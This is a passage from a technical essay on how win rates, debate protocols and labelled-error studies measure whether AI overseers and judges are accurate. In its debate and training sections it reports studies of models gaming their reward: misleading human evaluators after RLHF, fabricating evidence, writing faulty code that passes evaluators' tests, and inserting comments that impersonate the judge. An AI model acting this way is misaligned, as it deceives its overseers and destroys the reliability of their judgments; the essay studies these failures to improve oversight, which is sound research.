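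Under the normal model, a ten-point increase in win rate represents a larger improvement far from 50% than near it. Going from 50% to 60% against a fixed opponent raises *d* by 0.36, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 0.62.

Even results against a shared opponent can mislead. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, give an example with three sets of scores, which could belong to three critics:

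| Critic | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (60% of the time) or 5 (40%) | 3.2 |
| B | 1 (30% of the time) or 4 (70%) | 3.1 |
| C | Always 3 | 3.0 |

A has a higher average score than B and, if raters always choose the higher score, beats B 58% of the time. But B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 40% of the time, so comparing A and B by their win rates against C would put B 30 points ahead. Earlier examples of cycles involved several criteria or raters with different priorities, but here every rater uses the same single score.

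Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes also prove that independent, normally distributed scores can't produce such a cycle. If the scores also have equal spreads, the values of *d* add up along a chain of comparisons, so results against different opponents can be linked. Telling which critic is better from the 60% and 70% requires both such a chain and some evidence that the scores behave this way.

### How precise is a win rate?

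With 1,000 independent votes and a win rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 3 points. The true rate is plausibly between 57% and 63%, which corresponds to a *d* between 0.25 and 0.47.

Votes from the same rater usually aren't independent, because some people like A's style more than others do. The correction is the same as for several votes on one item. If each rater casts *m* votes and two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then

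effective number of votes = total votes / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 50 raters cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1. This modest correlation means raters' own long-run win rates for A have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The 1,000 votes then give only as much information as 1,000/2.9, or about 345, independent votes, and the margin of error rises to about 5 points.

| Raters | Votes each | Total votes | Effective votes | Margin of error |
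|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 909 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 459 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 10.0 points |

Asking the 50 raters for five times as many votes barely reduces the margin of error, which can't fall below about 4.3 points however many votes they cast. An experimenter with money for more votes should usually spend it on hiring more raters.

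Bootstrapping gives a margin of error without an estimate of ρ. To bootstrap by rater, a computer draws 50 raters at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculates the win rate from all their votes, counting each rater's votes once for every time that rater is drawn. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates. Bootstrapping by item works the same way but draws programs instead of raters.

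The rater version shows how much the result might change with other raters from the same pool, and the item version does the same for other programs of the same kind. Most experimenters want to generalise to both, so they should draw raters and items together. This tends to make the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. With only ten raters, however, any of these intervals is rough, and none of them accounts for a switch from lay raters to experts.

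An experimenter also has to decide whether to weight each vote or each rater equally. Suppose two raters cast 400 votes each and prefer A 65% of the time, while 40 others cast five votes each and prefer A 40% of the time. A wins 60% of the votes, but its average win rate across raters is 41%.

*Who's Winning?* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of reversal in a hypothetical trial that assigned whole groups of patients, such as hospitals, to a treatment. The treatment helped patients in large groups and harmed those in small ones. With ties counted as half-wins, the treatment had the equivalent of a 63% win rate when patients were weighted equally and 48% when groups were weighted equally. The better weighting depends on the question, so experimenters should choose it before they see the results.

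### More votes from AI judges

With enough votes from an AI judge, the margin of error becomes tiny, but it doesn't include the judge's bias. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scoring methods with human ratings of chatbots, summaries and translations. The two agreed on only about half of the pairs of systems. In about 30% of pairs, the automatic method reported a significant difference where people had found none, and in roughly 10% to 20% it significantly favoured the system that people thought worse. Those methods are much cruder than current AI judges, but AI judges could still make the same kinds of error.

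Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, use AI votes more safely. An AI judge votes on every item, people vote on a random sample, and the estimate is

human win rate on the sample − α × (AI win rate on the sample − AI win rate on all items)

where the experimenter chooses α to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people prefer A on 60% of the sample, while the AI judge prefers A on 58% of the sample and 55% of all items. The sample was probably slightly favourable to A, so with α at 0.5 the estimate falls to 58.5%. A judge that always favours A by the same amount raises both AI win rates equally, and the bias cancels.

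The method modestly reduced the number of human votes needed, by up to 12.2% with an existing AI judge and up to 24.8% after the researchers trained the judge on earlier human votes.

### Significant but trivial

A statistically significant win rate is one that chance alone would rarely produce if the overseers were equally good. With a million independent votes, a win rate of 50.2% is about four standard errors above 50%, which is very strong evidence that raters prefer A. But under the normal model, *d* is only 0.007. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* explains that more observations make the estimates of the averages more precise but don't reduce the overlap between the two sets of scores.

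The vigilant critic example shows why a small *d* isn't enough to dismiss a result either. Whether a 50.2% win rate is trivial depends on what happened in the comparisons that A won. An experimenter could read a sample of A's critiques from those comparisons, and should decide before the study how large a benefit would justify switching overseers.

### Ranking outcomes by severity

Medical statisticians have tried to account for severity in pairwise comparisons. Heart trials often combine several outcomes, such as death and hospital admission. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, objected that the usual analysis emphasises each patient's first event, which is often one of the less important ones. They proposed ranking the outcomes by severity before comparing patients.

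Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, explain how researchers usually calculate a win ratio. They compare every treated patient with every untreated one over the time they followed both. If one died earlier, the other wins. If death doesn't separate them, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If that doesn't separate them either, they tie. The win ratio is the number of wins for the treatment divided by the number of losses.

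In a trial of heart valves implanted through a catheter, the treatment won about 57.5% of pairs, lost 30.8% and tied in 11.7%. The win ratio was therefore 1.87, and the win difference (the share of wins minus the share of losses) was 26.8 points. Deaths accounted for 18.6 of those points.

An experimenter could rank the outcomes of code review in the same way. Raters would first check whether only one critic caught a disastrous fault, then compare other serious faults, then false alarms, and finally clarity. A rater could no longer choose a well-written critique over one that had found a security hole. Raters would also have to apply the same priorities, whereas raters asked for an overall preference can each set their own.

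However, the ranking doesn't stop frequent, trivial wins from deciding the total. Suppose the polished critic competes directly with the vigilant one and is clearer on every program:

| Deciding outcome | Vigilant critic wins | Polished critic wins |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous faults | 1% | 0% |
| Other serious faults | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% |
| Clarity | 0% | 99% |
| Total | 1% | 99% |

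The polished critic still wins by 99 to 1. Severity determines which critic wins each comparison, but every win counts the same. The total leaves out the breakdown by outcome, which is the useful part of the result.

Ajufo and colleagues make this objection to the win ratio, and real trials support it. Pocock and colleagues describe a trial of the drug dapagliflozin that ranked seven outcomes, from death down to losing at least 5% of body weight. The win ratio was 1.34 and clearly significant. Weight loss contributed nearly 5 points to the win difference, while none of the four most serious outcomes contributed more than 0.3 points in either direction. Pocock helped develop the win ratio, but he and his colleagues doubt that this analysis found a meaningful benefit.

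TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve repair, had a similar problem. Its win ratio was 1.48, but the treatment gained only 0.8 points on death or valve surgery and lost 3.0 on hospital admissions. It gained 14.4 points on patients' reports of their health, which could be biased because the patients knew which treatment they had received. Raters who know which critique came from the new overseer could be biased in the same way.

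In TRILUMINATE, 38% of pairs were tied, and Ajufo and colleagues argue that leaving them out greatly exaggerates the benefit. They prefer the win odds, which add half the ties to each side and come to 1.28, compared with a win ratio of 1.48. Pocock and colleagues think the win odds offer little insight and recommend reporting the win difference, 12.1 percentage points, alongside the win ratio. Readers can calculate all three measures if a paper publishes the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

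Another objection is that a tiny difference on a serious outcome overrides any difference on less serious ones. A treatment can win on survival because its patients lived one day longer. Some trials require a minimum difference before they count a win, and raters could ignore a slightly better description of the same fault. But a minimum doesn't help when many lesser problems add up. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* points out that no number of lower-ranked events can outweigh a higher-ranked one. A critic that found one disastrous fault in a program would beat a critic that missed it but found twenty serious faults the first had missed.

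People may also disagree about the ranking. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* ranks longer survival above everything else, but acknowledges that some patients and families wouldn't want survival with severe disability. Pocock and colleagues describe another trial whose investigators changed their ranking twice while it was under way. An experimenter who chose the ranking after seeing the votes could often determine the winner.

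One alternative is to give each outcome a weight. Pocock and colleagues say that disagreement over the weights has discouraged this in medicine, where it would mean deciding how many hospital admissions are as bad as a death. Weighting is often easier in code review, because a company can estimate the hours or money lost to a missed fault or a false alarm. Even rough estimates would rank the vigilant critic far above the polished one, and would still do so if the estimated loss from a disaster were wrong by a factor of ten.

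## When persuading the judge goes with accuracy and when it does not

In research on AI debate, a win rate is usually how often a judge sides with an AI that argues for an answer. The judge is the overseer, so this number measures how persuasive the AI is and doesn't compare overseers.

Counting how often an AI persuades the judge doesn't require an answer key. If more persuasive AIs also led judges to the truth more often, developers could improve oversight on questions that nobody can answer yet by training AIs to win arguments. There is reason to hope for this because, according to the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, refuting a lie should be easier than lying convincingly. In experiments, persuasion and accuracy have sometimes risen together and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

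### Arguing about a story the judge has not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The AIs could read the story, but the judge could not. In debate, two AIs argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one AI argued for a single answer, which was correct in half of the sessions, and answered the judge's questions. The AIs could quote the story, and software marked a quote as verified if it matched the text.

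The researchers made the AIs more persuasive by best-of-N selection, in which one model wrote N versions of an argument and a second model, which couldn't see the story either, picked the most convincing. Using this and a method of revising arguments after criticism, they built 20 debaters from four models, all now very old. The debaters competed in a tournament, arguing both sides of each question so that none had easier answers to defend. The researchers then converted the win rates to Elo scores, and no step in this process required the correct answers.

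They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions and checked the judge's choices against the answer key. Debaters with higher Elo scores led to higher accuracy. Consultants with higher win rates led to lower accuracy. With best-of-16 selection, the two methods compared as follows:

| | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
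| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. The results from human judges support debate over consultancy, but the trends relating persuasiveness to accuracy come from model judges.

### Why the sign differs

Suppose a judge sides with the consultant in a share *c* of the sessions where it argues for the correct answer, and in a share *i* of those where it argues for the wrong one. The two kinds of session are equally common, so

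win rate = (*c* + *i*)/2

accuracy = 1/2 + (*c* − *i*)/2

Greater persuasiveness improves accuracy only if it raises *c* more than it raises *i*. If a consultant always wins, the judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. If it wins 70% of the time, the judge's accuracy can be at most 80%, and if it wins 90% of the time, at most 60%.

Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. Their explanation is that developers had already trained these models to be truthful, so the models argued well for correct answers from the start and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

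In debate, the judge has to reject one side, so a debater that argues both sides of every question against a copy of itself always has a win rate of 50%, however accurate the judge is. The judge's accuracy is the share of these debates won by the copy with the correct answer. This share depends on the gap between the debater's Elo scores when it argues for the correct answer and when it argues for the wrong one.

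Suppose one debater scores 100 with correct answers and 0 with wrong ones, while another scores 400 and 300. The second is far more persuasive, but both have a gap of 100 points, so the judge's accuracy is 64% with either. The arithmetic doesn't require the gap to grow as debaters become more persuasive, so its growth in this experiment is a real finding.

The verified quotes probably explain much of why more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. Stronger debaters used more quotes, and a story usually contains more support for the correct answer than for the wrong one. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotes, and rose considerably when they removed the arguments instead. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

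The debates also needed a word limit because GPT-4-Turbo, the main judge, favoured longer arguments. Debaters' Elo scores rose when their limit went from 100 words to 200 and then 300. Without a limit, a debater could have risen in the ranking by writing more, without getting better at showing the judge which answer was true.

### Tasks where the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks. Three used articles hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

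Debate again beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, but the link between Elo scores and accuracy was weaker. On the tasks with hidden articles, more persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate judges. On the text tasks without hidden articles, the debaters differed little in either Elo or accuracy. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with persuasiveness. Picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's Elo score without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

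This comparison had only five debaters, too few to rule out a modest trend, but it suggests that the earlier result depended heavily on hiding the story from judges. Kenton and colleagues think that judges rely more on what debaters tell them when they can't read the text themselves. On the text tasks without hidden articles, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone, so a better debater had less to add.

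### When the AI picks its own answer

Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than the advice people normally get from AI. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given itself. That answer was correct for 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about as likely to follow the consultant's advice when it was wrong as when it was right.

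Like the rubber stamp described earlier, such a judge can be highly accurate and still catch almost none of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI picks the right answer 84% of the time, and a judge accepts its answer 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is 80.6%. If the AI instead faces an opponent, and the judge accepts 88% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, accuracy is almost the same, at 80.3%, but the judge catches 40% of the AI's errors instead of 5%.

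The numbers in that example are invented, but the study found the same pattern. In open debate, where one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones. This is a good trade if the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, because the AI learns to repeat a mistake each time the judge accepts a wrong answer.

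Recchia and colleagues found similar evidence in a trial with 192 people. They gave participants hard questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time and let them talk to the model. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

### What training for approval does

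Training changes the arguments a model writes, and can optimize much more strongly for persuading the judge than best-of-N selection, which only chooses among arguments the model already writes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two small models, now very old. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They could read the passages and run the code.

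The question-answering model had two versions, one trained with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other with a reward model that had learned from votes on Arena. In all three cases, people approved more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
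|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate on items the model got wrong both before and after training. Someone who saw only the approval figures would have concluded that all three models had improved.

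The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained question-answering model defended its wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators thought of.

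Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Why a measure loses value when people optimise it

The reward for programs shows how a good measure can become a poor one. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly tried a few simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Before training, this reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person did. Its correlation with one person's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

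Suppose that half of a model's programs are correct. Before training, 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones pass a few simple tests. If a judge approves every program that passes, the approval rate is 60%, and three quarters of the approved programs are correct. Training then rewards the model for passing those tests until 95% of both correct and faulty programs pass, while half of all its programs are still correct. The approval rate rises to 95%, but only half of the approved programs are correct. The judge applies the same rule, but passing the tests no longer helps distinguish correct programs from faulty ones.

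The tests were informative at first because faulty programs tended to fail them. After training on the tests, programs still had faults but no longer tended to fail. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A verified quote is harder to fake than a confident tone, so optimisation should reduce its reliability less. But a debater can still choose misleading quotes, and any cue may become unreliable if it is easier to add to a wrong answer than it is to produce a correct one.

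### Training against an opponent

Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will expose these tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to monitor it.

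When the model only had to convince the judge that its solution was right, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution and earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed about as accurate for much longer than without a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. This gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also held up afterwards, which matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

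The critic could also learn tricks. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, including those the model had solved correctly, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Kenton and colleagues think that without limits like the one on length, debate training will by default produce AIs that exploit the judge.

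The win rate between two players who train together can stay level while both improve, so the researchers had to match players from different stages of training to see who was learning. They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it had verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

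A critic that argues against an AI's answer does not help the judge if it knows no more than the judge does. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with a critic than when the judge heard only from the AI that proposed the answer. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

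In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge and debate made no difference. After the critic gave its opinion, these judges did much less checking of their own and treated that opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. The advice is sensible, although five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

### Persuasion where no answer is correct

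*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applied the same win rates and Elo scores to 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers first asked four models for their views several times in different words, and kept the questions on which each model's answer was stable. All four models had higher Elo scores when they debated for their stated view than against it.

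The researchers then had GPT-5-chat compare the arguments each of the four models had written for and against its own view. For all four, it rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. The more persuasive arguments were therefore the ones rated lower in quality, and without correct answers to check against, there is no way to tell whether persuasiveness or rated quality is the better guide to accuracy.

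Part of the conflict may come from the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, while GPT-5-chat assessed single arguments out of context. The debate judge also had strong leanings. When Carro and colleagues repeated a question with different debaters or in a different format, it chose the same side 78% to 86% of the time. A model may have won when defending its own view partly because the judge already favored that side. The second speaker also had an advantage when debaters took turns, winning significantly more than half of the debates in all but one pairing of models.

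People can also be persuaded in ways that have little to do with truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss political issues with either an AI or a human persuader. The AIs shifted people's views 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did.

The best predictor of persuasion was how many checkable claims the persuader made. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had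 practised against it.

These conversations were much like consultancy, with one persuader, nobody to object and little time to check the claims. The participants weren't trying to find a correct answer, and a paid judge might be more careful. But Hackenburg and colleagues give good reason to expect that an AI trained to persuade human judges would start by making more claims, which makes the word limits in the debate experiments look more important.

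### Recent trials with human judges

Two trials tested whether debate helps people who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AIs. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The largest drop under consultancy, from 65.5% to 52.6%, was among people with mainstream views whose consultant disagreed with their first answer.

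In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

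The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people, which gives a 95% interval from about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The earlier trial provides stronger evidence for debate over consultancy.

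The newer trial is more useful for its comparison with AI judges, which were given the same debaters and questions as each other. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates, improving from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The debates badly misled the small model Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

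Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. The contrast between the two kinds of group was clear only with seven judges, but it is a reason not to assume that discussion always favors the right answer.

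### What a protocol has to show first

Before researchers can use a win rate as a measure of accuracy, they need to test the protocol on questions with known answers and with AIs at several levels of persuasiveness. As the AIs become more persuasive, the judge's acceptance of right answers should rise more than its acceptance of wrong ones. In debate, the gap between a debater's scores when it argues for correct answers and when it argues for wrong ones has to widen. A single result, such as 76% accuracy, shows that a protocol works with one debater, but not that it would work better with a better debater.

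The test also has to apply at least as much optimization pressure as the intended use. In the mathematics experiment, the accuracy of the model without a critic rose and then fell, while its reward rose throughout. A short test would have shown only that reward and accuracy rise together. Evidence from best-of-16 selection is an even weaker guide to long training runs.

An experiment's judge, type of task, length limits and means of checking evidence should all match the intended use, since changing any of them can weaken or reverse the result. Researchers should report the judge's overall accuracy and how many wrong answers the judge accepts, and compare both with the judge working alone. Otherwise a judge who defers to a mostly correct AI will look like a good overseer.

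Even if a protocol passes, it has been tested only on questions that somebody could already answer. Relying on its win rate for harder questions assumes that wrong answers to those questions are no easier to defend. If that assumption is false, a judge is least able to notice on the hardest questions.

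## Evidence that ties a win rate to accuracy

A comparison study can support a claim about accuracy only if at least some of its items are labeled with the correct verdict. How much these labels add depends on which items are labeled and what the labels record.

### Counting the discordant items

Suppose experts work out the correct verdict for 300 programs without seeing either overseer's critique. Raters also compare A's and B's critiques of each program, with one vote per program and no ties allowed.

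| Which overseer is right | Programs | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 210 | 126 |
| Only A | 36 | 28 |
| Only B | 18 | 6 |
| Neither | 36 | 22 |
| Total | 300 | 182 |

A is right on 82% of the programs and B on 76%, so the gap is 6 points. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of programs that only A and only B got right, and N is the total, the 95% interval for the gap is approximately

(*a* − *b*)/N ± 1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/N) / N

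which runs from about 1 to 11 points. If A and B had each reviewed a different set of 300 programs, the same accuracies would give an interval from about −1 to 13, because differences in how hard the programs are would no longer cancel.

The labels also help explain the win rate. A won 61% of the votes, which would mean a 21-point gap in accuracy under the four premises set out earlier. Raters usually chose the correct overseer on the discordant programs (40 of 54), but they also chose A on 60% of the concordant programs, where the overseers were both right or both wrong. A finished 32 votes above an even split, and 25 of those came from the concordant programs.

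To measure the gap in accuracy between A and B, experts only need to label the 54 of the 300 programs on which the two overseers' verdicts differ. Those labels don't give either overseer's accuracy, though, because they don't distinguish the 210 programs that both got right from the 36 that both got wrong.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for a difference in accuracy on shared items is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. If A and B are equally accurate, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, so the split between *a* and *b* should look like a series of coin flips. The test statistic is

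*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

Here it is 18/√54, or 2.45, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time.

Concordant items don't appear in the formula because they add equally to both overseers' scores. Adding 2,700 easy programs that both overseers get right leaves *z* at 2.45 but shrinks the accuracy gap from 6 points to 0.6. The test can show that A is more accurate, but readers need the gap and its confidence interval to judge whether the difference matters.

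When there are few discordant items, researchers can calculate the coin-flip probabilities exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where one method alone is right on eight and the other alone on one. Nine coin flips split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time. With only five discordant items, the probability can't fall below 5%, because even a five-to-none split has a probability of 6.25%.

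A large gap can therefore be weak evidence. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two AI models on German questions with incomplete background information. GPT-4o mini led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 14.3 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would occur about 39% of the time if the models performed equally well. These figures are consistent with a set of 28 questions in which only GPT-4o mini succeeded on eight and only Gemini succeeded on four.

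The exact test is also more conservative than necessary. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact result. In a medical study where 16 patients improved after a treatment and 6 got worse, the exact test gives 5.3% and the mid-p version 3.5%. The mid-p test's error rate did not exceed the nominal 5% in any of the 9,595 situations they examined. They also describe a more complex test whose probability, unlike the *z* above, depends on the number of concordant items. It usually gives almost the same answer as the mid-p test.

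All these tests assume the labels are correct. If the experts mislabel a tenth of the discordant programs at random, the expected gap in the example falls from 6 points to 4.8. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes as A, their errors bias the result in A's favour, and collecting more labels won't remove that bias.

### Planted faults and expert-marked errors

When experts can't reliably find natural faults, experimenters can get labels by planting faults, as the CriticGPT researchers did. They then know where each planted fault is, and can test for false alarms by also giving the overseer the original program. The original may contain a fault of its own, so someone should check apparent false alarms before counting them against the overseer.

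*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The datasets contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Some of the errors are AI models' own mistakes, and others were introduced deliberately by people or models.

When the errors in a solution are marked, researchers can test whether an overseer rejected it for the right reason. In a comparison of three now-old models on hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. Verdicts alone would have made the three models look about equal, but a developer trying to fix the solutions would have had good reason to prefer the critiques from Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini.

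The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but gave a wrong account of its errors. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts' low agreement may reflect ambiguity in the task. An AI model decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, so its mistakes affect these scores.

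The main objection to such datasets is that their faults may be easier to find than the ones that matter, or different in kind. Experts can mark only the errors they are able to find, and someone who plants a fault may choose a kind that is simple to insert. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they introduced are partly artificial and may differ from the errors of a model that is trying to deceive its overseer.

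A different mix of faults can reverse a comparison. Suppose the faults are either slips in a single line or errors in the design of the whole program:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slips caught | 90% | 80% |
| Share of design errors caught | 30% | 60% |
| Planted faults (80% slips) | 78% | 76% |
| Faults in real use (30% slips) | 48% | 66% |

A has a small lead on the planted faults, but B catches far more in real use. Reporting sensitivity for each kind of fault would let readers recalculate overall sensitivity for the mix of faults in their own work. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) similarly tests whether a newer model rejects more flawed problems than an older one in each of five flaw designs. A breakdown by kind of fault can't cover kinds that nobody thought to plant.

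### Checking only what an overseer flagged

Experts can also save work by checking only the faults that an overseer reports. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI judges that reviewed individual steps of AI agents handling customer service and data-analysis tasks. Human annotators judged 555 of the judges' 1,131 flags "spot on". They judged that another 289 pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and that 287 should not have been raised.

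About a quarter of the flags were therefore false alarms. The false-alarm rate also depends on how many sound steps a judge passed, so it can't be calculated from this share alone. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations also can't show how many errors the judges missed, and explain that checking everything would have required annotators to do the judges' work from the beginning.

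The two measures can favour different judges, as the results for two of the judges in the study show:

| Judge | Flags | At a real error | Share of flags at a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 248 | 216 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 362 | 84% |

Qwen3's flags were slightly more reliable, but GPT-OSS-120B found 68% more errors. These counts are comparable because both judges reviewed the same steps. The total number of errors in those steps is unknown, however, so the share each judge caught is also unknown. If there were 400 errors, Qwen3 caught 54% and GPT-OSS-120B caught 91%. If there were 2,000, they caught 11% and 18%.

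The ratio also depends on what counts as catching an error. On the data-analysis tasks, Pisupati and colleagues calculate that GPT-OSS-120B's sensitivity was 74% higher than Qwen3's when only "spot on" flags count. If flags that explain the error badly count too, the advantage falls to 41%.

Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of exercise tests for heart disease. Some patients who test positive go on to have the definitive test, but very few who test negative do, so the verified cases alone give a biased estimate of the exercise test's accuracy. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* explains that unequal checking can lead researchers to choose the wrong one of two screening tests.

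Checking a random sample of the unflagged items is a good remedy. Suppose an overseer flags 200 of 1,000 programs and experts find that 150 of these are faulty. The experts also check 80 of the other 800 at random and find four faulty ones, which suggests about 40 in all 800. The overseer's estimated sensitivity is 150/190, or 79%. Counting only the four found, instead of the estimated 40, would give 150/154, or 97%.

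The estimate is rough, because finding four faults in a sample of 80 is compatible with about 16 to 97 missed faults in total. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 91%. If missed faults are rare, experts have to check many unflagged programs to narrow that range.

### Pairs with one sound and one faulty answer

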